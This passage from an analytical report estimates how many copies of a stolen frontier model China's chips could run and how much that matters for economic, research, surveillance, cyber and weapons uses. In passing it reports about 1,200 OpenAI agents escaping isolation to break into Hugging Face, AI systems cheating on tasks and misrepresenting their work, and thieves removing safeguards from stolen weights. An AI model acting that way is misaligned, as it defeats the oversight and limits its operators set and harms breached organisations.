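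Corvino then assumed that only 20 per cent of China's chips are in use at any moment. The others are in transit, in unfinished clusters, between training runs or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 20 per cent gave him 2.8 million, the same total as Zakaria's. This is weak confirmation, because assuming 10 per cent would have given 5.6 million and assuming 30 per cent would have given 1.9 million. If a state could use only 20 per cent of its stock for the stolen model, it could run between 400,000 and 1.4 million agents. But idle chips are the easiest to reassign, so a government that urgently wanted more copies could probably run more than that.

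Electricity is unlikely to limit the number of copies. OpenAI's data centres drew up to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, China's 3.5 million would need about 4 gigawatts. The real figure is higher because Chinese chips are less efficient. IFP reports that Nvidia's best recent servers do 2.5 times as much work per watt as Huawei's large CloudMatrix system. Even 10 gigawatts would be manageable for a country with several times the generating capacity of the United States.

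Power can still be scarce locally. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, most of the licensed H200s had to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot power them.

Software could matter more. Chinese-made chips made up about half of the stock inside China at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. Zuo and colleagues' results on Huawei chips show that good engineers can overcome these problems for a well-known model, but a thief might have to repeat the work for each brand of chip. Repairs would also be difficult, since Nvidia would not service smuggled chips.

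### Chips scattered among owners

Control of China's chip stock is divided among technology companies, start-ups, universities and state bodies, and some holdings are very small. Epoch AI cites a smuggler who told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time.

Such holdings would still be useful, since a company with 300 H200s could host 12 replicas of the 3-trillion-parameter model. The harder problem is gaining control of the chips, because the government would have to persuade or compel many owners to give up hardware they use themselves. Each additional site holding the weights would also make the theft harder to keep secret.

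Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the American laboratory Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Because China's chips are scattered among companies, either Chinese developer would have only a tiny fraction of the national capacity if it stole a model and had to run it on its own chips.

### Absolute and relative scarcity

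American ownership is far more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than the middle estimate for all of China a year later. Google and four other American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The main American cloud companies held about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. Adding IFP's estimate of the American share of 2026 production brings the total to about 28 million if new Nvidia chips are counted by their 8-bit speed, or 36 million if their faster 4-bit arithmetic is fully counted. The United States would then have eight to ten times the middle estimate for China. The low and high estimates for China widen that range to between five and 24 times.

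The gap in the number of copies each side can run may be even larger, because newer chips can serve more users than their arithmetic speed suggests. Their advantage may be smaller, though, than the forty-fold margin in NVIDIA's tests with coding agents. IFP cites another NVIDIA comparison in which a B200 produced only 4.3 times as much as an H200, at 20 tokens a second and without the large networks that favour newer chips. The advantage is greatest for large models and fast responses.

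China's chip supply looks much stronger, however, when compared with that of the stolen model's owner. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of them to serve users. Half of the chips then in China would have made a slightly larger fleet than the one serving OpenAI's users. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years, so the comparison may already be out of date. But it shows that a state that pooled its country's chips could run a stolen model on a scale close to that of a leading laboratory, even if the country had far less total computing power than the United States.

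The relevant comparison depends on what the state wants from the theft. Heim's argument about "AI employees" concerns economic competition, where the ratio is enough, however many million copies China ran. The ratio also matters in a research race, where an American lead could grow.

Chip controls limit the value of a stolen model only if China has useful work for more copies than it can run, regardless of how many copies the United States runs. Even at the low estimate, China would have enough chips to run 50,000 agents that search for software flaws, but it would not have enough to run an agent for every office worker.

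Chinese demand for AI is therefore better evidence than the ratio. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) point out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that Chinese companies cannot get enough advanced chips from domestic factories, and Feith cites complaints of shortages from Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. Corvino's estimate of current use seems to contradict these accounts, since it implies that most of the country's chips are idle. Perhaps he missed some demand, or perhaps the companies that complain lack the best chips while weaker ones go unused.

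Demand is growing fast enough to use up much of the spare capacity. Corvino considers twofold, fivefold and tenfold growth during 2026, and notes that worldwide token use has been rising about fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, ordinary users and training would need about 2.3 million working H100-equivalents, two-thirds of the middle estimate for China's stock. At tenfold growth they would need 4.4 million, more than the whole stock, and every copy of a stolen model would displace other work. If demand only doubled, about 2.5 million H100-equivalents would be left over. If all of those were installed and working, they could run more than three million coding agents without displacing other work.

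## How economic, research and military value grows with the number of copies

How much more three million agents are worth to a state than 300,000 depends on the work it gives them. A state that loses nine-tenths of its copies may lose nine-tenths of its capacity to watch camera feeds, but perhaps only half to three-quarters of its speed in AI research. In the economy, it would stop using agents for the least valuable jobs first. The premise that most of a stolen model's value comes from running very many copies is therefore stronger for surveillance than for AI research or economic work.

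### Copies as extra workers

Heim's comparison of AI systems to employees shows how many workers a country can deploy, but not how much value each one adds. An economy with few agents tends to use them where they are worth most, so each additional agent adds less value than the one before.

Suppose a country has work for a million agents. The best 100,000 jobs are worth $50 an hour each, the next 400,000 are worth $10, and the last 500,000 are worth $2, for a total of $10 million an hour. If the country could run only 100,000 agents, it would lose half of that value, because the remaining agents could do the best jobs. It would lose nine-tenths if every job were worth the same.

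The example assumes that the copies go to the most valuable jobs. A market roughly achieves this, because the price of computing rises until the users with the least to gain drop out. A government that reserved a stolen model for a few favoured agencies might allocate the copies less well.

The same chips could also run a domestic model, so theft adds only the difference in value between the stolen model and the domestic one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 on complex reasoning and agent tasks. If a domestic model can already do the $2 jobs and most of the $10 jobs, the stolen model adds value mainly on the 100,000 most valuable jobs, and a small number of copies is enough to gain most of that value.

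### Supervision, trust and integration

Agents also need people to direct and check them. Some of the best evidence comes from AI companies, because they have strong reasons to adopt their own products quickly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026. In August, AI completed only 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with no more than high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Chan and colleagues add that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people still have to step in.

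*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that this need may last. In its model, better agents reduce the human effort that a task takes, but don't change how that effort grows as tasks get more complex. The paper compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that limits how much adding processors can speed up a job when only part of it can be divided among them. If 5 per cent of a job needs a person, a fixed staff can do at most 20 times as much work with agents as without them, however many agents it has.

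Firms also have to connect agents to the systems they already use, and more chips would not solve access problems. Brookings describes Chinese smartphones whose agents can order food and book tickets but have had trouble getting into major apps such as WeChat.

### The diffusion view

Some analysts think national advantage depends less on the number of chips than on diffusion, the spread of a technology through the organisations that could use it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) criticises American security circles for treating competition with China as a sprint to artificial general intelligence. It describes the competition as a "diffusion marathon" instead and proposes a national strategy for it.

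China already puts a lot of effort into spreading the use of AI. According to Brookings, China's "AI Plus" initiative supports the use of AI in research, manufacturing, education and health care, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face. People who download a model run it on their own chips, so China can spread its models abroad without using Chinese chips to run them. A thief could hardly spread a stolen model this way, because publishing the weights would expose the theft and give the model to every rival.

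Chips still matter on the diffusion view. Heim also concludes, in a RAND commentary, that America's real advantage lies in deploying AI and integrating it into the economy, but treats chips as what makes this possible. Somala separates innovation from diffusion and thinks China may be better placed to compete on diffusion. The dispute is about which input runs out first. Extra chips do little for firms that are slow to reorganise their work around AI, but firms that reorganise quickly soon need more of them. Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained about shortages, which suggests that some firms have reached that point. Chip controls would therefore limit a thief more if diffusion were fast.

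### Parallel researchers and the exponent λ

For research, economists often assume that the speed of progress is proportional to

*N*^λ,

where *N* is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. The exponent determines how much progress a state keeps if it has a tenth of the researchers:

| λ | Speed of progress with a tenth of the researchers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 18% |
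| 0.6 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 63% |

There are two main reasons for λ to be below 1. First, researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's efforts, which economists call "stepping on toes". Second, some steps have to wait for others. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

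Estimates of λ vary widely. In *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, Sequeira and Neves (2020) combined the results of earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2, with higher values where the studies measured research input as labour. They found some evidence of publication bias. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Forethought uses 0.6 but says it knows of no good evidence.

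Most of these figures come from human research, and AI copies differ from people in ways that both raise and lower λ. Trammell notes that new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and records. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

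The stepping-on-toes problem is smaller if a state spreads its agents over many subjects. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) considers a scenario in which a developer runs agents on a hundred fields, telling them little more than to make important progress. With a tenth of the copies, a state might cover only a tenth of the fields, though it could choose the most promising ones. The paper also warns that agents could produce more in a month than researchers in a field can read in a year, in which case additional copies would add little that anyone could use.

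### Tests with teams of agents

Recent experiments give some idea of λ for AI agents. In *Agensh* (2026), teams of agents had six hours to reproduce complex existing programs. On average, their versions passed 19 per cent of the tests with one agent and 29 per cent with 128. On the document converter pandoc, the pass rate was 34 per cent with one agent, 51 per cent with 128 and only 55 per cent with 1,024, eight times as many.

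Pass rates may understate the value of extra agents, because the remaining tests are probably harder. Speed is closer to what λ measures. The team of 128 had passed 30 per cent of the pandoc tests at the 30-minute checkpoint, a level that the team of eight first reached at 90 minutes. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.4, though this is a rough figure from one program.

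*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work as an organisation, in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. Across 12 tests, the organisations scored about as well as a single agent that wrote the same number of tokens, and their estimated running time was roughly a third as long. If all nine agents were working, that implies a λ of about 0.5. The gains were largest on office and professional work that the agents could divide, and there were none on the programming tests.

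Other results suggest that adding agents helps less. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel scored 21 per cent higher than one on a programming-contest problem, but no higher than one on nanochat-autoresearch, the task closest to AI research. In the formula that *AIRA_2* (2026) fits to the performance of research agents, extra agents help less when each already has a lot of time. A state with few chips could make up some of the difference by running its agents for longer.

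Organising the copies better can raise the returns. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that had specialised roles and shared their findings wrote programs for AI chips that took 2 to 28 per cent less time to run than those written by agents working independently. To get these gains, a thief would need such methods as well as the weights, although the methods are easier to reinvent than a frontier model.

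### What numbers cannot replace

Under the formula *N*^λ, all researchers count equally, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of AI labour available for them. Stealing a better AI model raises that share, which running more copies of a weaker one could not do.

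Tadepalli's model also shows how the tasks left to people limit the value of a huge fleet. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of research tasks and a country has 1,000 human researchers. With Tadepalli's baseline assumption about how well one kind of task can make up for another, the results are:

| AI labour, in human researchers | Total research effort, in human researchers |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11,000 |
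| 100,000 | 68,000 |
| 1 million | 207,000 |
| 10 million | 315,000 |

In this example, the country loses a third of its research effort if it falls from 10 million agents to 1 million, and five-sixths if it falls from 100,000 to 10,000. Chip controls therefore damage AI research most when they keep the number of agents small. Above a certain number, the shortage of human researchers matters more, and adding agents could never raise total research effort above about 370,000.

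### Chips for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Forethought assumes that half of software progress comes from researchers' thinking and half from computing power for experiments. The exponent for researchers alone is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. A laboratory with a tenth of the AI researchers but the same computing power for experiments would move half as fast. A state with a tenth of the chips has to cut both researchers and experiments, so the full exponent of 0.6 applies and its speed falls to a quarter.

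Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* were more optimistic. According to Forethought, they expected a tenfold cut in computing power to slow their work by only 40 per cent. But they were working with human colleagues, whereas a thief with less computing power would also have fewer AI agents to do the work.

Careful thinking might replace some experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on four laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which is above 1 if one can readily replace the other and below 1 if both are needed. The paper's first model gave an estimate of 2.58. Its second, which accounted for experiments near the frontier getting bigger as models do, gave one indistinguishable from zero. If the second estimate is right, extra agents would be almost useless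 without more experiments. The study cannot establish which estimate is right, because it has only 27 observations and assumes that every laboratory always used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI that research labour and computing power are probably complements, like labour and capital in American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution at 0.7. But a stolen model might itself reduce the number of experiments needed. *TasteVal* (2026) measures AI systems' "research taste", meaning their judgement about experiments, and argues that better taste yields more progress from the same computing power. A thief who steals the weights also gets whatever research taste the model learned in training.

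Sometimes a laboratory is limited by how it uses its chips. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a system with over a thousand agent sessions had about five requests waiting for each chip, yet the chips were only about 13 per cent busy. Each agent kept a chip reserved while it did other work, so adding agents would probably only have lengthened the queue. After the researchers changed this and made other improvements, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many candidate programs an hour on the same chips.

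### Whether a small lead compounds

Somala claims that "even small initial advantages in inference capacity can compound" into a potentially decisive lead. More research agents would make more discoveries, and those discoveries would make the agents better at choosing what to try next, which would speed up progress further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

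Forethought's formula can test the claim about small leads. Suppose two countries start with the same software, keep their chip stocks fixed and learn nothing from each other. If one has 20 per cent more chips, it is about 12 per cent faster at every stage (1.2^0.6). The slower country would need about six weeks longer to match what the faster one achieves in a year. If the faster country had ten times the chips, the gap would be three years. These ratios are the same whether or not progress accelerates, because both countries pass through the same stages.

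A delay matters more when progress accelerates. In 41 per cent of Forethought's simulations, at least three years of progress happen within four months. At that pace, six weeks bring as much progress as about a year at the ordinary rate. A small lead in chips could then be decisive, but only if the leader used those weeks to do something its rival could not undo.

Progress may not accelerate. Tadepalli finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of simulated cases, but says this figure should not be read as a probability. Chan and colleagues think the evidence favours acceleration, but list obstacles, including training runs that take three months or more.

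Trammell adds that today's tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once, and that raising this limit is itself a research problem. If the limit rose more slowly than the number of AI researchers, an explosion would be slower or might not happen. The limit also matters for a thief. If only 100,000 agents could work usefully on AI research at a time, a country with chips for a million would have little advantage over one with chips for 200,000, except that it would have more chips left for experiments.

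Theft also weakens the compounding claim, because a leader's software advantage lasts only while its rival cannot copy it. A state that has stolen one model may be able to steal the next, and repeated theft would give it much of what the leader's larger fleet of copies had discovered.

Heim describes a slower kind of compounding, in which AI raises productivity and the richer economy strengthens national power. This depends on AI spreading through the economy, not on an explosion in AI research. The million-jobs example suggests that a country with a tenth of the copies could fall behind by much less than tenfold.

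### Military uses on a large scale

The output of continuous surveillance comes closest to growing in proportion to the number of copies. Heim points out in *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* (Welch and Schneider, 2023) that many people can use the same data or algorithm at once, but a chip running one person's program is not available to another. If each camera feed or telephone line takes up one running copy around the clock, a tenth as many copies can monitor a tenth as many feeds or lines.

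A state that uses a stolen model for surveillance can reduce the number of copies it needs by screening the feeds with a small model first. If it watches a million feeds and the small model passes on only the most suspicious 1 per cent, it needs 10,000 copies of the stolen model instead of a million. If it later has to cut that number by nine-tenths, it will lose the least suspicious cases first, provided that the small model ranks them well.

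Cyber campaigns also need more agents as the number of targets grows. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be taking hacking tests in isolation, coordinated, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face. Running 1,200 agents would take fewer than 900 H200 chips at the rate of 1.4 coding agents per chip in NVIDIA's tests. Sustaining groups of that size against 1,000 organisations at once would take 1.2 million agents, slightly more than the low estimate of what China could run on half its chips.

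The value of a thief's copies also depends on how many copies the defenders run. Chan and colleagues note that attack and defence could both speed up in largely digital fields. If the stolen model's owner can run ten times as many agents as the thief to find and repair flaws, the thief's agents will find fewer left to exploit. Chan and colleagues also warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. The ratio of the thief's copies to the defenders' therefore matters more for these uses than for domestic surveillance.

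Large numbers of drones or ground robots depend on a different supply of chips, because each machine needs a model on board. A drone that relies on a distant data centre stops working properly if the enemy jams its radio link. Brookings notes that storing weights at lower precision lets developers run models outside large data centres, possibly even on personal devices. But a device with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 32 billion parameters at half a byte each, about 1 per cent of a 3-trillion-parameter model.

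A thief would therefore have to use the stolen model to train a much smaller one. This training requires data-centre chips only once, however many drones the state then builds. After that, the size of the force depends on small chips, batteries, motors and factories, and China is strong in many of these areas. Brookings reports that delivery drones and autonomous vehicles are becoming common in Shenzhen and Shanghai, and that Chinese companies are racing to produce thousands of humanoid robots. Controls on data-centre chips would do little to limit the number of such machines, but they could make the small models worse by reducing the computing power available to train them.

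Planning and design depend least on the number of copies. In the same 2023 interview with Heim, Schneider contrasted 2,000 GPUs modelling a nuclear weapon with the far greater computing power that future training runs might need. Once a state has a good war plan or weapon design, it gains little from more agents producing the same one. A military research programme with many projects running at once would benefit from more copies much as AI research does, but it would also have to wait for physical tests.

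## Uses of a stolen model that need only a few copies

Some uses of a stolen model would need only a few servers, and no export control can keep a few servers from a state or a well-funded group. China probably has chips equivalent to about 3.5 million H100s, while one copy of a 3-trillion-parameter model fits on 24 H200s. If the worst result of a theft would be one break-in at a weapons laboratory, preventing the thief from also running an agent for every office worker would do little to reduce the harm. This is the most serious objection to relying on chip controls after a theft. The evidence for this objection is good for targeted hacking but weaker for most other uses.

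### The test for a low-volume use

A use is low-volume if one success is worth a great deal and further copies add little. Suppose that only the first success counts and that it is worth *V*. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, *k* independent attempts with success probability *p* are worth, on average,

*V* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*).

If *p* is 30 per cent, seven attempts have an expected value of 92 per cent of *V*, and a thousand more can add at most the remaining 8 per cent. The state has useful work for only a few copies, so *D* is small in the earlier formula min(*C*/*c*, *D*) and the state's stock of chips hardly matters.

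The theft matters only if the stolen model can also do work that the models the thief already had could not. Plenty of harmful work does not meet this second condition, because an open-weight model does it well enough.

### Breaking into one network

The best evidence on cost is the set of results AISI published in December 2026 from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that the fictional company does sensitive commercial research and that its network follows much of the standard security advice. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy has no deliberate weak path for a model to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's systems without human help.

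| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

A thief could match these speeds on modest hardware. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If the model wrote 1 per cent of them, as in SemiAnalysis' recordings of coding agents, it wrote about 13 tokens a second on average, less than the 20 a second that an ordinary running copy produces. In NVIDIA's tests, the H200 ran 1.4 agents per chip. At that rate, 24 chips would run 33 agents and could finish about 50 such break-ins a day. So the smallest fleet that can hold a very large model may already exceed what a low-volume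 use needs.

The older model's failure matters as much as the newer models' low cost. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so more copies of it would probably have helped little, as in Tadepalli's model of AI research.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) warns that the models ran with their safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the public versions. That caveat does not apply to a thief, who can remove the safeguards from stolen weights. Zorz lists other caveats that do matter, including that no security team was watching the network, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Few real companies have a network as small as the one in the test or keep all of it on their own premises.

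The lack of a security team probably inflates the models' results most. In a simulation, a failed attempt costs only money, but in a real network it may alert the target and make the next attempt harder. The attempts are then no longer independent, and the formula above overstates the benefit of making seven of them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that stealth has improved less than other skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on tests of evading detection, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not break into any fully hardened target, but it consistently found and exploited serious flaws in other systems.

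These abilities are also new. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in tests from April 2026, Anthropic's model became the first to take over a weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. Eight months later, two models could take over a better-defended network every time, and the faster one's median run used fewer than 100 million tokens.

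### Finding software flaws

An attacker who cannot get in through known weaknesses may look for an undiscovered flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates this search from the next step, building an exploit (a working way to use the flaw). On about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. This looks like another gain in quality that extra copies of an older model could not easily replace.

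Epoch AI was less sure about the search for flaws. Serious flaws recorded across 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to secure their software, so the rise may reflect spending as much as skill. That sum would pay for roughly 600,000 runs at the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra break-in. The rise is therefore evidence of what a very large campaign can find, but it gives little indication of what a thief with three servers could do.

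Some of the work doesn't need a frontier model. Epoch AI cites the start-up AISLE, which says that small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. In curl, a much-audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. It raised few false alarms elsewhere, which would help a small group that has few experts to check the results.

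The search improves with scale, as defenders of chip controls can point out, but only slowly for any single target. Each doubling of the tokens adds about the same amount to the success rate. In AISI's example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points, so a tenfold cut in tokens would lower the success rate by about 18 points. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* finds the same logarithmic pattern in longer attacks, with no sign of a plateau.

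A thief with 24 chips and only one target doesn't have to accept that cut, because it has enough compute for 50 million tokens many times over. The cut would hurt a thief that wanted to find flaws in hundreds of products or gain access to thousands of organisations. The reply therefore holds for mass hacking, but it is a weak answer to the objection, which is about a single break-in.

### Attackers against defenders

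A second reply is that defenders, who have more copies, will find the flaws first. Epoch AI notes that the search for flaws suits many defenders working in parallel. The model's owner also had it before the thief did and can use it for defence.

A simple race shows how much the numbers help. Suppose both sides search one product with the same model, starting at the same time, and the defenders have *R* times as many agents. If all flaws are equally hard to find, the attacker is first to any given flaw with probability 1/(1 + *R*). With *n* flaws, the chance that the attacker is first to at least one is

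1 − (*R*/(1 + *R*))^*n*.

| Defenders' agents per attacker's agent | 1 flaw | 10 flaws | 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The United States has perhaps eight to ten times China's computing power. In this race, that margin would not reliably protect a product with ten flaws, because the attacker needs to find only one. A thousandfold margin would protect it much more reliably, and defenders could easily have that margin against a thief with 33 agents. But *R* counts only the agents examining the same product. The thief can assign all 33 to one neglected program, while the defenders have to cover every program that someone might attack.

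How well defenders can protect software also depends on how many flaws it has. Curl had very few left to find, so even a modest advantage in agents would protect it fairly well. For older software with hundreds of flaws, defenders would need to search for a long time before an attacker got the model. They also have to fix the flaws they find, and every user has to install the fixes.

Developers are fixing software flaws faster. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. As of early November 2026, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers' use of flaws.

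Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers who combined freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access. The attackers worked fast, searched exhaustively and spent little. The NCSC gave no figures for the computing used, but said the tools were cheap to run at scale.

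These attackers used weaknesses that were already known but that organisations had left open. The NCSC says ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. Giving defenders more copies of a model does little for an organisation that doesn't act on what the copies find. David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences are not mature enough to rely on.

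The report also weakens one version of the objection, because stealing a frontier model adds little to ordinary cybercrime if cheap open models are enough for it. The theft matters for attacks on well-defended targets, but stealth is important in those attacks, and the NCSC has so far found AI-driven attacks easy to detect.

### Research problems and software projects

Research problems suit a stolen model that can run in only a few copies, because each problem needs to be solved only once. The start-up Physical Superintelligence (PSI) says its system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, open since 2009, in early November 2026. The system produced a complete proof on the third day of a run and then improved it twice, according to 凤凰网's *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026). The result means that quantum computers can need exponentially fewer reads of their input than classical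 computers only if the problem has some structure to exploit, according to Swayne's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

The computing power used in three days depends on how many copies of the model run. One copy at 20 tokens a second writes about 5 million tokens in that time, and a thousand copies write about 5 billion. PSI's system ran on its own infrastructure and called an unreleased Anthropic model, but the news report doesn't give the number of copies or the cost.

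The proof would also have been worth little to a state that kept it secret. Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that it rules out a class of speedups that most experts did not expect to exist, and does not change how anyone builds quantum computers. A secret method for breaking a common cipher would be worth much more. But a state cannot know in advance which problems AI can solve, and trying hundreds of them to find one is not a low-volume use.

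A software project gives a clearer idea of how many copies a large task needs. GitHub used AI agents to rewrite the more than 800,000 lines of code behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months. The AI bill was about $120,000, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) in the newsletter Engineer's Codex. At the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in, $120,000 would buy about 52 billion tokens. If the model wrote 1 per cent of those tokens and read the rest, about three copies working day and night could have done the job in the same time. Prices vary between models, so the real number could be several times higher or lower, but even 30 copies would fit on the 24 H200s.

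The project still depended on people, since one engineer directed most of the work with support from a team. Although one rewrite takes little compute, most of the value of AI in software comes from doing thousands of such projects. Rewriting software would be a low-volume use for a state only if one program mattered far more than the others, such as the control software for a weapon.

### Weapons advice and intelligence analysis

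Expert advice takes few tokens. If a weapons team asked 1,000 questions and the model wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning and explanation for each, one copy could answer them all in less than six days. The thief could first train away the model's refusals.

The usual reply is that a weapon requires more than advice. In the RAND report *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that controls such as export limits only delay the spread of AI models, and that governments should use the delay to guard the other inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm. Those inputs may stay scarce after the models no longer are.

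This argument is most convincing for nuclear weapons, since no advice can replace fissile material. It is less convincing where the materials have ordinary uses and practical skill is the main obstacle, because a patient expert adviser might help a team correct its mistakes. Sytsma's framework is an economic model and does not test how scarce any particular input is. Direct evidence is also harder to get for weapons than for hacking, which AISI can test from start to finish on a simulated network.

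The model's advice would most help someone who had the materials for a weapon but not the knowledge. A state with a weapons programme has materials, laboratories and scientists, so physical steps hold it back less, but it would learn less from the model. A small group without experts would learn more, but it has less of the material and equipment it needs.

Intelligence analysis is low-volume when the material is limited and one discovery matters, such as the identity of a spy. Suppose an agency has stolen 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. At the rate DeepSeek reported for its service, one server of eight H800s could read them all in 23 minutes. A larger model that read ten times more slowly would need less than four hours. Reasoning about the contents would take longer, but only the few documents that seemed important would need it. Reading everything that a whole population writes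 would need a large fleet, for the same reasons as mass surveillance.

### Studying the model and copying its skills

A thief can also study the model by examining its design, looking for prompts that defeat its safeguards, and trying those prompts on the owner's public version. Much of this work needs only one or two copies.

Using the model's answers to train another model takes more computing, though generating the answers takes little of it. The three Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation collected about 16 million exchanges. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, that is 16 billion tokens. At DeepSeek's average of 1,070 output tokens a second per chip, 24 chips would need about a week to produce them. At a tenth of that speed, they would need ten weeks. Long records of agents at work would take far more computing, since a single one can contain 500,000 output tokens.

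The second stage, training the new model on these answers, can require a large cluster, and so can running that model for many users. A small fleet of chips is therefore enough to extract much of the stolen model's knowledge, but the thief needs many more chips to turn that knowledge into a product or a new frontier model.

### Why small fleets are hard to detect

If export controls cannot prevent someone from assembling a small fleet of chips, governments might hope to find it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how countries could check one another's use of AI chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, because secret data centres may be hard to find. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, or countries could verify the location of new chips by measuring how quickly they respond to servers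 around the world.

Scher and Thiergart mainly worry that a state could spread a large training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, and they conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. A copy of a stolen model running on 24 chips would use about 1/200 as many as such a site. If it drew as much power per chip as OpenAI's data centres, it would need about 27 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten electric kettles.

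In one of their more promising methods, inspectors would restrict the flow of data in and out of each group of chips, so that the groups could not train a model together but could still generate text. A country could therefore comply fully with the agreement while running stolen weights. Their example is a group of 128 chips connected by fast links. If the chips were H200s, that group could hold five replicas of the 3-trillion-parameter model and run about 180 agents.

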